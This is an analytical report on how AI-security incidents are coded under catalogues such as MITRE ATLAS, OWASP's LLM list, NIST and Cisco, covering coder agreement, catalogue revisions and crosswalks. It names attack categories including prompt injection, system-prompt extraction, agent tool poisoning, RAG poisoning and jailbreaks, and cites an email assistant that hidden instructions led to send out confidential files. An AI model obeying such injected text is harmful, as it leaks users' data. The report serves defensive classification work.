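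*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on a random sample of 150. Agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for the way the AI system had failed, so the paper treats its findings about failures as provisional. One likely reason is that press reports usually describe who was hurt but seldom how the system worked. The same gap would make attack methods hard to code.

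Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) report the closest test to coding attacks in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*. Three of them tagged five cases with their own scheme for AI security incidents. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags the coders share divided by the number of different tags they used between them. If one coder chooses A, B and C and another chooses B, C and D, the index is 2/4, or 0.5.

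Agreement among the three coders averaged 0.71, ranging from 0.65 to 0.78. This is encouraging, but the index doesn't correct for chance, the coders had helped to write the scheme, and they coded only five cases. They disagreed most about harm, on which the coders of child-related incidents did better. Bieringer and colleagues point out that two of the three had much less background in classifying harm than the third.

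Coders also have to agree on which incidents to include. The AIAAIC repository, another public collection, lists smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) objects to this entry on the grounds that no AI application caused the smog. If one person selects the incidents before two others code them, kappa won't measure disagreement about which ones belong.

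### Evidence for the four main catalogues

Of the four catalogues, only OWASP's list for language models has a published study that comes close to a test of agreement. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who both help lead the OWASP project, had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 candidate entries. Using human checks, they estimated that the models' labels were right 93% of the time for prompt injection and for supply chain risks, but 13% of the time for "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", which covers attacks on the numerical representations that a system uses to search documents.

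Lambros and Wilson attribute much of this difference to how clearly each definition separates an entry from similar ones. For instance, the models struggled to tell the exposure of hidden instructions from prompt injection, because attackers often expose the instructions to write a better injection. A deepfake video that spreads political disinformation fits three entries: misinformation, weaponised abuse of AI, and the bypassing of safeguards through images or sound. Lambros and Wilson say that human reviewers can't reliably separate these three either.

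A single reviewer, the project's author, decided the correct labels for 1,200 incidents. He coded each one before seeing the models' answers, and his first choice differed from theirs 75% of the time. His final choice differed in 553 cases, or 46%. If both figures cover all 1,200 incidents, he switched to the models' answer in at least 347. He may have noticed his own mistakes, or seeing the models' answers may have swayed him. A second reviewer would help show which, and Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that one person's labels can't measure agreement between people.

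Their study includes a kappa of 0.20, but that figure measures agreement between two rankings of risks, one from an expert vote and one from incident counts, not agreement between coders.

I found no studies of whether different people assign the same codes when using NIST's index, ATLAS, Cisco's framework, the OECD's incident database or the MIT AI Incident Tracker. I also found none for people who label harmful content under the schemes discussed earlier, or who assign CWE entries to software flaws. Such studies may exist. Cunningham and Dotter describe new case studies and a new process for submitting material to ATLAS, but no test of whether analysts use its codes consistently. Such a test would be worthwhile, since MITRE itself coded two similar email attacks differently, one as "Triggered" and the other as "Indirect".

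### Evidence from ATT&CK

Researchers have tested agreement more often for ATT&CK, the catalogue on which MITRE modelled ATLAS. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), Ryan, Noor and colleagues labelled sentences from reports on real intrusions. The annotators for *CTI2TTP* (2026) also labelled sentences from such reports, while those for *CTI-HAL* (2025) marked passages in longer reports. For *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers checked existing labels.

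| Study | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Choose techniques for sentences from 83 reports | Mean κ 0.68 |
| *CTI2TTP* | Choose techniques for sentences | Mean κ 0.76 |
| *CTI-HAL* | Find and label passages about the hacking group APT29 | Mean alpha 0.70 |
| *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* | Check 147 existing labels from 25 reports | Weighted κ 0.67 |

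These similar figures measure agreement on different tasks, checking a label and choosing one from about 200. Ryan and colleagues also calculated their figure after annotators had reconsidered 981 sentences because agreement was low. Even then, agreement on 49 of the 114 techniques stayed below 0.7. Ryan and colleagues left out sub-techniques, so their study doesn't measure agreement at ATT&CK's finest level.

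Annotators can disagree more than an average score suggests, as one report in *CTI-HAL* shows. One annotator marked 22 passages and the other marked 19. Under one method of matching the text, they had 11 passages in common and gave 8 of them the same label. Alpha for this comparison was 0.67, which counts as substantial agreement. But together they had marked 30 different passages, so they agreed on both the passage and the label in only 27% of cases. The alpha apparently covers only the passages that both annotators marked.

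Companies also differ in how they use ATT&CK. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined 37 threats, such as particular malicious programs, that at least two of three security products had rules to detect. They found that the vendors assigned techniques in "equally-valid but inconsistent ways". An analyst might therefore draw different conclusions about the same threat depending on which product detected it.

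MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has studied a different kind of ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Techniques*, Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025) call a technique ambiguous when its visible traces don't reveal whether someone meant harm. An attacker may look up a computer's network settings, for example, but so may an administrator. Two analysts could give this the same ATT&CK code and still disagree about whether an attack took place. Feffer and colleagues suggest checking who acted, when, and what happened before and after. In a later phase, *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) scored log sources by how much they help with this decision. Analysts face the same difficulty with model extraction when they can see only the queries.

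The ATT&CK results probably apply broadly to ATLAS, because analysts who use it also have to find separate steps in a long account and choose among overlapping techniques. ATLAS has about half as many techniques, which should make the choice easier, but its boundary between injection and jailbreak is unsettled and analysts have had less practice using ATLAS. The ATT&CK figures are a poor guide to OWASP's list or Cisco's framework, where an analyst is more likely to label a whole incident than each sentence of a report. Members of a busy response team would probably agree less often than researchers trained for the task.

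### Language models as coders

A language model can code thousands of incidents cheaply, using the same instructions each time. This makes the results more consistent, but the model can also repeat the same mistake across many incidents.

Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models against their human labels. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's codes that are correct with the share of the correct codes that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.22 without ATT&CK definitions, and another scored 0.32 when it could consult relevant ones. Some errors came from matching words instead of meaning. In one report, an attacker "staged" ransomware on several computers, and a model chose "Data Staged", a technique for gathering stolen data before sending it out.

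None of these models was among the strongest available in 2026, so their scores don't show the most that language models can do. Ryan and colleagues also cite earlier work by Haque and colleagues in which a third of the models' wrong answers were techniques under the correct tactic. Those answers would still be counted correctly in a report that gave only tactics.

ChatGPT did somewhat better with AI incidents. Bieringer and colleagues measured its agreement with their human coders at around 0.55 on the Jaccard index, compared with 0.71 among the coders themselves. They recommend using language models only to support human annotators.

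Models do much better on narrow questions. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators labelled five security attributes of software tools, such as each tool's sensitivity, with a kappa of 0.95. This supports using facets, because a model that can't choose reliably from a hundred entries might still correctly identify who supplied the hostile text and whether any data leaked.

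### What helps coders agree

Written decision rules seem to help people assign the same code. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two people tested draft rules on about a fifth of 156 service failures, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. When the team later recoded 31 failures, kappa was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. However, the coders had only four causes to choose from, so written rules probably wouldn't help as much with Cisco's 112 sub-techniques.

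Discussing trial cases can greatly improve agreement. The web security experts also scored written explanations of attacks, and at first some pairs agreed little more than chance on whether an explanation was complete. After a calibration exercise, kappa was at least 0.88 on every part of the score. But *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* also reports that when another expert rechecked a separate set, a related measure of agreement was 0.59, compared with 0.72 and 0.74 among the original experts. A group may not write down everything it learns in discussion, so a compiler should test the written rules on someone who didn't take part.

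An *exclusion note* explains when not to use an entry and which one to use instead. MITRE could add one to "Indirect" that tells coders to use "Triggered" whenever hostile text stays inactive until a user's next request, or MITRE could allow both codes. Cisco could write a similar note for its two scam entries. Such notes are most useful where coders have already disagreed, so it helps to publish agreement for each entry as well as the average.

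Worked examples show how a rule applies to messy facts, as long as they explain why a code was chosen. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, another scheme used with the AI Incident Database, has annotators save the relevant text and their reasons. Annotators also mark each answer as "known" or "potential", according to Paeth and colleagues. A later reader can then tell whether two annotators understood the rule differently or made different guesses about missing facts.

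Allowing several codes removes some forced choices. Ryan and colleagues assigned at least two techniques to 40% of the sentences that received any. If coders could record only one code, they might agree completely about what happened and still choose different ones. When several are allowed, though, one coder may record two codes and another five, so the instructions have to specify how minor a step can be and still count.

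Whichever of these aids a team uses, it should measure agreement before the coders settle their differences. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* did this, and its coders then resolved their disagreements by discussion. Agreement measured after that discussion would have been close to 1 however unclear the categories were.

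## How catalogues change and what happens to old codes

Two analysts who agree about an incident may give it different codes if they use different editions of a catalogue. Until the autumn of 2025, ATLAS had no "Triggered" entry for injected text that takes effect after a later event. An analyst who coded a hostile email that summer would have chosen "Indirect", while a colleague who coded the same email a year later could have chosen "Triggered". Someone comparing the two years might wrongly conclude that attackers had changed their methods.

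Publishers change their catalogues in five main ways.

| Change | Effect on the code | Effect on existing records |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an entry | The entry gets a new code | Old records stay valid, but some would now get the new code |
| Renaming an entry | The code stays the same | Searches for the new name miss records that contain only the old one |
| Moving an entry | A nested code changes, an opaque one doesn't | Totals for both parent categories change |
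| Splitting or merging entries | One code becomes several, or several become one | A program can usually convert merged records, but someone may have to reread split ones |
| Retiring an entry | The code has no current entry | Readers can't look the code up unless the publisher keeps a note |

### How ATLAS has grown

MITRE ATLAS had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques when its website launched in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021). The October update added two case studies but left the number of techniques unchanged (MITRE, 2021). The ATLAS change log lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for September 2025, and the July 2026 data file has 101 techniques. ATLAS therefore gained almost as many techniques in those ten months (35) as in the previous 51 months (36).

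Much of this growth comes from MITRE's work on agents, so it is a poor measure of how quickly attackers invent new methods. For example, poisoning an agent's memory got its own code only in September 2025. If a company counts no such cases in 2024 and six in 2026, attacks may have increased, or its analysts may have used a broader code in 2024 because ATLAS had nothing closer. The company would have to reread its 2024 cases to find out.

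ATLAS had 16 tactics in June 2021, 15 in September 2025 and 16 again in July 2026. MITRE had imported 14 of the original 16 from ATT&CK. Judging by the dates in MITRE's data file, it gave ten of these their own ATLAS entries in January 2022 and the other four between October 2023 and October 2025. The last was Lateral Movement, so an analyst using the September 2025 edition had no ATLAS tactic for an attacker who spread from one system to another. A count of zero for that tactic in older records may only mean that it had no code.

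MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly. The ATLAS change log has entries for 18 of the months between June 2021 and October 2025, with gaps of up to seven months. Cunningham and Dotter say that MITRE moved to monthly releases so that updates would reach users faster. But a company that codes incidents all year and always uses the latest release will now use 12 editions a year.

MITRE has also changed how it numbers editions of ATLAS. The September 2025 data was v5.0.0, while the July 2026 release is 2026.07. The newer file also has a separate format version, 6.0.0, so a reference to "ATLAS version 6" identifies the file's format but not which entries it contains.

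### Labels for the strength of the evidence

MITRE ATLAS introduced maturity labels for its techniques in September 2025. A technique is "Feasible" if it has been shown in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in an authorised test attack or a demonstration on a realistic AI system, and "Realized" if real attackers have used it.

All three labels appear under one technique, "AI Agent Tool Poisoning" (AML.T0110), which covers tampering with the tools an agent uses. Hiding instructions in a tool's description is "Demonstrated". Hiding malicious code in the tool itself is "Realized", and MITRE cites an email tool that stole users' messages. Having a tool return misleading responses is only "Feasible".

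If investigators find a real attack that used misleading responses, MITRE can change the technique's label to "Realized" without changing its code. A company that tests only for "Realized" techniques would then need a new test, even though ATLAS had no new entry. The number of "Realized" techniques can also rise when investigators uncover an old incident, so a yearly increase doesn't show how many methods attackers began using that year.

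### New names and new definitions

Renaming an entry does little harm if records include its code. CIRCL's *mitre atlas attack pattern*, an older copy of MITRE ATLAS, calls AML.T0005 "Create Proxy ML Model". The current name is "Create Proxy AI Model", but a search for the code finds both. In October 2021 MITRE renamed two ATT&CK techniques to use more inclusive language. One of them, T1557, changed from "Man-in-the-Middle" to "Adversary-in-the-Middle" but still referred to the same attack.

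A new name sometimes suggests a different scope. In September 2025 MITRE renamed AML.T0053 from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". An attacker can get an agent to use a tool without compromising the tool, so the new name fits cases that the old one seemed to exclude. An analyst who finds few early cases under this code should check whether people avoided it because of its old name.

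A changed definition is harder to notice when the name stays the same. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, contains an older definition of AML.T0110, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, in which the attacker compromises harmless tools that an agent already uses. The July 2026 definition in ATLAS also covers tools that are malicious from their first release.

MITRE added AML.T0110 in March 2026 and widened its definition within about four months. A tool that was malicious from the start falls outside the old definition but inside the new one. A chart of tool poisoning for 2026 could therefore show a rise in August just because analysts had started using the wider definition.

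The July definition also excludes cases where a harmless tool passes on hostile text from another source unchanged. For these, MITRE tells analysts to consider indirect prompt injection or AML.T0099, which covers poisoned data sources. This should make new records more consistent, but earlier analysts may have classified such cases differently.

### Moving an entry to another parent

In April 2026 MITRE added sub-techniques to the part of ATT&CK that covers industrial control systems, such as those in power stations. It turned nine existing techniques into sub-techniques. For example, it placed "Default Credentials" under "Insecure Credentials", together with "Hardcoded Credentials", which covers passwords written into a device's software.

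These nine entries needed new codes because an ATT&CK sub-technique's code contains its parent's number. MITRE marked the old entries as "revoked" and named the replacement for each, so a program can convert old records without anyone rereading the incidents. Analysts also get a single total for all insecure credentials, where they previously had to add the totals for two techniques.

Moving a technique to another tactic doesn't change its code in ATT&CK or ATLAS, but it does change the totals for each tactic. An analyst who recalculates last year's totals with this year's matrix may get different figures from the same records. If the analyst doesn't state which matrix they used, readers may mistake the difference for an error.

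### The split of Defense Evasion

The same ATT&CK release, v19, split the tactic Defense Evasion into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". The old tactic covered both disguising a malicious program as an ordinary file, which is now Stealth, and switching off antivirus software, which is now Defense Impairment.

Suppose a company has 40 old steps coded only as Defense Evasion. A program can't count how many belong under each new tactic, so someone has to reread the cases or leave the steps in a separate group. If the company also recorded the technique for each step, a program can usually look up where MITRE now puts that technique. MITRE published guidance on the change and explained the reasons for it.

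In July 2026, three months after ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic in two, ATLAS release 2026.07 still had a single Defense Evasion tactic, AML.TA0007, linked to the old ATT&CK tactic, TA0005. TA0005 no longer matches the whole ATLAS tactic, whether it now stands for one of the two new tactics or for a retired one. MITRE may have corrected the link in a later monthly release. The ATT&CK split probably remains, since MITRE lists 15 tactics for company networks in both v19 and v20, compared with 14 in the October 2025 release.

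To copy the split into ATLAS, MITRE would have to decide whether a jailbreak impairs a defence or needs a different tactic. ATLAS defines the tactic as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, which is close to "Stealth". But MITRE also lists jailbreaks under it, and a user who talks a chatbot out of its safety rules isn't necessarily hiding.

### Three ATLAS codes that probably merged

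Three techniques are missing from the July 2026 ATLAS file but still have pages in D3FEND: *Publish Poisoned Datasets* (AML.T0019), *Publish Poisoned Models* (AML.T0058) and *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0104). On 31 July 2026, MITRE created a broader technique, *Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts* (AML.T0115), with three sub-techniques that match the missing entries.

| Old code | Old name | Probable replacement |
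|---|---|---|
| AML.T0019 | Publish Poisoned Datasets | AML.T0115.000, Datasets |
| AML.T0058 | Publish Poisoned Models | AML.T0115.001, Models |
| AML.T0104 | Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool | AML.T0115.002, AI Agent Tools |

The new entries don't mention the old codes, but good evidence points to a merger. The descriptions of AML.T0104 and AML.T0115.002 share several phrases and give the same examples of places to publish a tool, including GitHub, npm and OpenClaw Hub. Two other entries in MITRE's file are last dated 27 May but link to AML.T0115 or its dataset sub-technique, which didn't exist until two months later. MITRE must have updated those links, presumably because their old targets had gone, without changing the dates.

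If the table is right, old records are easy to convert because each missing code has one replacement. An analyst can also count all three kinds of poisoned artifact together under AML.T0115.

The tool entry's older description mentions tools that contain a prompt injection, while the new one also mentions hidden code and misleading responses. Analysts can assign the new code to old records, but a later rise in cases may partly reflect the longer description.

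The merger turned three techniques into one technique with three sub-techniques, so ATLAS's technique count fell by two even though it still covers the same subjects. The July file's count of 101 techniques therefore slightly understates how much ATLAS has grown.

### Retired entries that come back

MITRE labels entries that leave ATT&CK as revoked, deprecated or deleted. A revoked entry has a replacement, a deprecated entry is no longer in use and has no replacement, and a deleted entry is no longer in the data. Someone with old records can convert a revoked code to its replacement, but has to keep a deprecated code or classify the case again.

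MITRE sometimes brings back retired entries. In v20, released in October 2026, it brought back "Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means", a technique for attacking mobile phones last seen in v11. A year earlier, it had brought back another mobile technique, "Abuse Accessibility Features", last seen in v6. If MITRE had given either entry's number to a different attack in the meantime, it would have had to choose a new number for the returning entry, and old records would seem to describe the wrong attack.

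A publisher should therefore never reuse a number. ATLAS has 101 techniques numbered between 0000 and 0115, so 15 of those 116 numbers are empty. MITRE loses little by leaving them empty because it still has thousands of unused numbers.

A gap in the numbering, such as the missing AML.T0009, doesn't show whether MITRE retired an entry or never published one. A line for each retired entry, giving its old name, the last edition that included it and the reason for its removal, would make this clear.

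### OWASP reuses its codes in every edition

OWASP can't follow this rule while its codes also show a ranking. Excessive agency and improper output handling have appeared in all three editions of the language model list, but one has moved up the ranking and the other has moved down.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | 8th | 6th | 3rd |
| Improper output handling | 2nd | 5th | 10th |

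The 2023 entry "Insecure Output Handling" became "Improper Output Handling" in 2025 and moved from LLM02 to LLM05. Chang's slides give both names for LLM05:2025, probably because the entry was renamed and someone put the new code beside the old name.

Suppose a company recorded five cases of "LLM02" in 2024 and 20 in 2025, using the latest list each time. The five are cases of insecure output handling, but the 20 are leaks of sensitive information, which took second place in the 2025 list. The company can't tell from these figures whether either problem became more common.

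The last place has changed even more. LLM10 meant model theft in 2023 and unbounded consumption in 2025, and improper output handling was tenth in 2026. MITRE cites "LLM10:2025" for its defence against requests that use too many resources. Without the year, a reader with the newest list would look up advice on handling a model's output, which has little to do with limiting resource use.

### Changes in NIST's and Cisco's catalogues

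NIST's 2024 report had no attack codes. Anyone updating records based on that report to use the codes in the 2025 index has to match names and definitions by hand, and similar names can be misleading.

The 2024 report had a category called "abuse" for attackers who used indirect prompt injection to turn a system to their own purposes. The 2025 index instead has "misuse", for attackers who get around the owner's restrictions, and doesn't list indirect prompt injection there. A program that replaced "abuse" with "misuse" would put the indirect prompt injection cases in the wrong category.

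NIST's draft revision will require another comparison because it has a separate index for attacks on agents. Its new document number also makes it less obvious that it continues the same series. Contracts that cite a NISTAML code should therefore name the 2025 report, AI 100-2e2025, rather than just "the current NIST taxonomy".

Cisco's first report gives AITech-1.3 one meaning in the main text and another in the appendix, so even citing the edition doesn't make clear which is meant. Cisco may have renumbered its entries during drafting and updated only part of the document.

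A program that imports the appendix must also handle the line labelled AITech-10.2.1, which probably combines a technique and its sub-technique. Splitting it in two would make the counts match the report's totals, but someone should check the result because the missing entry might have had a different name.

### Keeping old records usable

An analyst should record the catalogue's version beside every code. Tenzir, which makes software for processing security data, documents a log format with fields for the tactic, technique, sub-technique and ATT&CK or ATLAS version. The version field is recommended but not required, so a log can follow the format without showing which version its codes come from.

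An incident's date does not reliably show which edition of a catalogue was used to code it. An analyst may code a March incident in September, and the publisher may give conflicting dates for the same entry. For example, MITRE's change log lists "Triggered" among the additions for September 2025, but the data file dates the entry to November.

Readers also need the old definitions. MITRE's *Version History* links to preserved copies of the ATT&CK website, so someone with a record coded in v16.1 can look up what its technique meant in that version. The number before the point changes with each main release, and the number after it usually changes for small corrections. Recording v16 is therefore normally enough, though v16.1 is safer if the exact wording matters.

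Publishers should provide redirects that tell people and programs which codes replaced an old one. ATT&CK's "revoked by" entries already do this for one-to-one replacements. When a publisher splits a code, the redirect should list the possible new codes and explain how to choose between them, because assigning every old case to one new code would add information that the original record doesn't contain.

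A publisher can check some of its links automatically by comparing a link's label with the name of the entry it leads to. In the July 2026 ATLAS file, an entry about stolen web cookies contains a link labelled "Steal Web Session Cookie" that leads to AML.T0103, "Deploy AI Agent", instead of the correct code, AML.T0113. A check that looked only for missing codes would pass this link because AML.T0103 exists.

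MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a project, ATT&CK Sync, to help organisations adopt new ATT&CK versions. The ATLAS team keeps a copy among MITRE's public code. Whatever tool a company uses, it should keep the original code and edition alongside any converted code. If the conversion turns out to be wrong, the company can then redo it without working out what the first analyst chose.

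## Mapping the catalogues onto each other, and where they disagree

Converting codes between two editions from the same publisher is easier than converting between catalogues from different publishers. A company might record its incidents under ATLAS codes while its insurer asks for NIST codes and its developers work from OWASP's list. The company then needs a *crosswalk*, a table that shows which entries in one catalogue correspond to which entries in another.

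Many crosswalks pair two codes without explaining how they are related. The codes might stand for the same attack, one attack might be a form of the other, or the two might share only a few cases. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) point out in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* that people who use such a link still have to read both definitions, so it saves them only a little time. Their guide sets out NIST's method for stating how two entries are related.

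### Five possible relations

If we treat an entry as the set of all cases that fit its definition, two entries can be equal, one can contain the other, they can overlap, or they can have nothing in common. NIST's method has a term for each possibility. The *SKOS Reference*, published by the standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), defines similar terms for SKOS, a vocabulary for linking classification schemes.

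| Relation of A to B | NIST's term | SKOS property | Example (A; B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | exactMatch | Membership inference (NIST); membership inference (Cisco) |
| A is narrower | Subset of | broadMatch | Energy-latency (NIST); unbounded consumption (OWASP) |
| A is broader | Superset of | narrowMatch | Prompt injection (ATLAS); indirect prompt injection (Cisco) |
| They overlap | Intersects with | No exact equivalent | Data poisoning (NIST); supply chain (OWASP) |
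| Nothing in common | No relationship | No property | Membership inference (NIST); cost harvesting (ATLAS) |

The SKOS names are easy to misread. "A broadMatch B" means that B is the broader entry, so it corresponds to NIST's "subset of". If two entries partly overlap, whoever compiles the mapping would have to choose between closeMatch, for entries similar enough to replace each other in some searches, and relatedMatch, for entries that are more loosely associated. Neither property shows that some cases fit both entries and others fit only one.

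A *typed* link states how two entries are related, and the type affects what software may do with them. Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates* gives the example of a program that may merge two entries joined by exactMatch but not two joined by closeMatch. A program that merged energy-latency with unbounded consumption would count some cases of model extraction as attempts to slow a system down.

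Two careful people can assign different types to the same pair because they compare different things. Scarfone and colleagues therefore ask compilers to record whether they compared the wording, the meaning or the results. Their example is a pair of nearly identical requirements from two NIST frameworks, one about "users" and the other about "individuals". The wording only overlaps, but the requirements are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people. Attacks that use different methods can also have the same result. Querying an API and disturbing a computer's memory cells may both reveal a model's parameters, but a defence against one won't stop the other.

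Scarfone and colleagues also recommend writing down who will use the crosswalk, why they need it, what kinds of entry it links, in which direction, and how complete it is meant to be. A crosswalk for an insurer might need only the strongest match for each code, but one for testers should probably include partial matches too, because testers may otherwise miss related attacks.

Set relations work best when both catalogues list the same kind of thing. Prompt injection can cause a leak of sensitive information, but it isn't a kind of leak, so "narrower" would be wrong and "overlapping" would hide the fact that one can cause the other. NIST's method has other relations for cases where one item helps to achieve another, including "precedes", which means that one has to happen first. Scarfone and colleagues designed it for security requirements, but it would suit the steps of an attack. They also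 accept that some projects will need their own relations, for example to link a technology's components to threats and countermeasures, which their method doesn't cover.

### Why links can't simply be chained

A company without a crosswalk from ATLAS to Cisco's framework might convert its codes from ATLAS to NIST and then from NIST to Cisco. Whether this works depends on how the codes are related at each step.

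| A compared with B | B compared with C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | The same relation as between B and C |
| Narrower | Narrower | A is narrower than C |
| Narrower | Nothing in common | Nothing in common |
| Narrower | Broader | Nothing certain |
| Overlapping | Overlapping | Nothing certain |

Chaining two valid links between catalogues can produce a false one. Suppose one crosswalk links NIST's data poisoning to OWASP's supply chain entry, because an attacker can publish a poisoned dataset. Another links OWASP's supply chain entry to credential theft in Cisco's framework, because a malicious software package can steal passwords. A program that chained them would link data poisoning to credential theft, even though changing training examples is unrelated to stealing passwords.

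W3C allows programs to chain only exactMatch links. It excludes closeMatch to avoid what it calls "compound errors", small differences that add up over several steps. Programs also can't infer a third broadMatch link from two others, although the table shows that this would be sound for exact sets. The caution is sensible because people draw the links, and their definitions are rarely precise. If each link in a chain of three has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three are right is about 73%.

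A program can turn a typed crosswalk into an untyped one by deleting the types, but it can't restore them afterward. Scarfone and colleagues note that software can convert most of their set relations into "helps to achieve" relations automatically. The exception is "intersects with", which shows that two entries overlap but not how, so an expert has to look at each of those pairs again.

### Crosswalks already in use

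Kiribuchi and colleagues, of Japan's AI Safety Institute, matched their own list of 11 main attacks to the codes of NIST and ATLAS. They group attacks by technical method, so several NIST codes often share one row. Their NIST table includes 22 of the 23 codes in the 2025 index, all except NISTAML.037.

They found no NIST code for two of their attacks, code injection and adversarial fine-tuning (harmful further training of a finished model). They found no ATLAS match for five: attribute inference, property inference, prompt stealing, adversarial fine-tuning and Rowhammer. In attribute inference, the attacker works out an unknown detail about someone in the training data. In property inference, the attacker works out a general fact about the data, such as the share of women. These gaps date from 2025, and some may have closed. MITRE's definition of a jailbreak now includes changing a model's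 weights to remove its refusals, which probably covers some adversarial fine-tuning.

Neither table specifies how the entries it links are related, which makes some rows hard to use. The row for evasion lists three ATLAS techniques, "Evade ML Model" (the attack itself), "Craft Adversarial Data" (preparation for it) and "Erode ML Model Integrity" (a possible effect). An analyst who recorded all three for every evasion would count one attack as three, and might record an effect that never occurred.

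The row for prompt injection has six NIST codes and four ATLAS codes, so a program that used it to convert between NIST and ATLAS would produce 24 pairs. One good pair is NIST's "Prompt Extraction" with ATLAS's "Extract LLM System Prompt". But the program would also pair "Prompt Extraction", which takes text out of a system, with "RAG Poisoning", which plants hostile text among the documents a system searches.

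Kiribuchi and colleagues match Rowhammer to NISTAML.031. They also match ordinary model extraction to NISTAML.031, and to AML.T0024.002 in ATLAS. A program following these links would list Rowhammer as covered by ATLAS, although the Rowhammer row in their ATLAS table is blank. If they had marked Rowhammer as narrower than NISTAML.031, the program could have stopped at that link.

In its data file, MITRE links ATLAS techniques to ATT&CK techniques without specifying how they are related. "Search Open Technical Databases" (AML.T0000) is linked to the ATT&CK technique of the same name, T1596. Two of its three sub-techniques, for research preprints and technical blogs, are also linked to T1596, so the links can't all mean equivalence. The shared name is also misleading, because the ATT&CK technique covers records of internet domains, certificates and network scans, while the ATLAS technique covers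 research papers and blogs. An analyst who replaced AML.T0000 with T1596 would be recording a different kind of search.

Cisco's earlier taxonomy table listed matching OWASP and ATLAS entries side by side. Chang and colleagues instead compare their framework with laws. They describe goal hijacking as an AI-specific example of three offences in the Budapest Convention on cybercrime: illegal access, data interference and system interference. This could help a lawyer find the relevant treaty articles. But an attacker's objective and a criminal offence are different kinds of thing, and whether hidden instructions in an email amount to illegal access depends on national law.

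*Ontologies*, which formally describe the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them, do use typed links. Golpayegani and colleagues built the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) to help companies document risks under the EU's AI Act. AIRO has 56 kinds of things, such as "threat", "vulnerability" and "consequence", and 61 relations between them. VAIR adds 402 more specific terms.

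Neither is a crosswalk between attack catalogues, but AIRO offers a way to combine their entries without treating them as equal. For the email assistant that sent out confidential files, the hidden instructions would be a threat, the assistant's access to every folder a vulnerability, the leak a consequence, and the harm to the people named in the files an impact. A record could then use a NIST code for the threat and an OWASP code for the vulnerability.

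IBM's research group reused AIRO in Risk Atlas Nexus, its set of tools for working with AI risks. Golpayegani and colleagues cite this as evidence that their work is useful outside universities, but don't describe how IBM maps one catalogue's entries to another's.

### Six threats in four catalogues

The table compares each catalogue's closest entry with the definition in the first column. "Broader" means the entry also covers other cases. The relations are judgements based on published names and definitions, and some are debatable.

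| Threat | NIST, 2025 | ATLAS | OWASP, 2025 | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: tampering with training data | NISTAML.013: equal | AML.T0020: equal | LLM04: broader | AITech-6.1: broader |
| Evasion: altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong | NISTAML.022: equal | AML.T0015: broader | No entry | OB-011: overlapping |
| Membership inference: finding out whether a record was in the training data | NISTAML.033: equal | AML.T0024.000: narrower | LLM02: broader | AITech-8.1: equal |
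| Supply chain: tampering with a component before the victim gets it | NISTAML.05: equal | AML.T0010: equal | LLM03: broader | OB-009: broader |
| Denial of service or cost: making a system unavailable or expensive to run | NISTAML.014: narrower | AML.T0029 and AML.T0034: each narrower | LLM10: broader | OB-013: equal |
| System-prompt leakage: obtaining the developer's hidden instructions | NISTAML.035: broader | AML.T0056: equal | LLM07: overlapping | AISubtech-8.4.1: equal |

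Ten of the 24 comparisons are equal, none of them in OWASP's column. OWASP has to fit everything into ten risks, so its entries are usually wider than a single attack. LLM04, for example, covers tampering with the model as well as with its training data. A company can safely convert a NIST code for data poisoning to LLM04, but it has to reread the case to convert LLM04 back.

In LLM07, OWASP's main concern is that developers put passwords or access rules into a system prompt. An attacker who obtains a system prompt with no sensitive content has still carried out the corresponding ATLAS technique, but has exposed little that concerns OWASP.

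Matching entries by name works worst for evasion. NIST's entry covers inputs such as an altered stop sign. Cisco's "Adversarial Evasion" contains techniques called "Environment-Aware Evasion" and "Model-Selective Evasion", with variants such as "Defense-Aware Payloads" and "Conditional Attack Execution". These sound like attacks that adapt to their surroundings or avoid detection, with fooling a classifier at most a small part. A tester interested in road signs might find "Image Manipulation" or "Sensor Spoofing" more relevant, which belong to two other objectives.

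Smaller differences also affect counts. Cisco's framework lists "Knowledge Base Poisoning" as a variant of "Training Data Poisoning", although a system may consult a knowledge base only after training. ATLAS's evasion technique includes deepfakes, which an attacker generates from scratch. ATLAS lists membership inference under attacks through a model's API, which leaves out attackers who have a copy of the model and examine it directly.

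### Where the compilers agree and disagree

Five of these six threats appear in all four catalogues, and the sixth, evasion, appears in three. The catalogues also use similar terms. For example, NIST and Cisco both use "membership inference", and all four use "supply chain".

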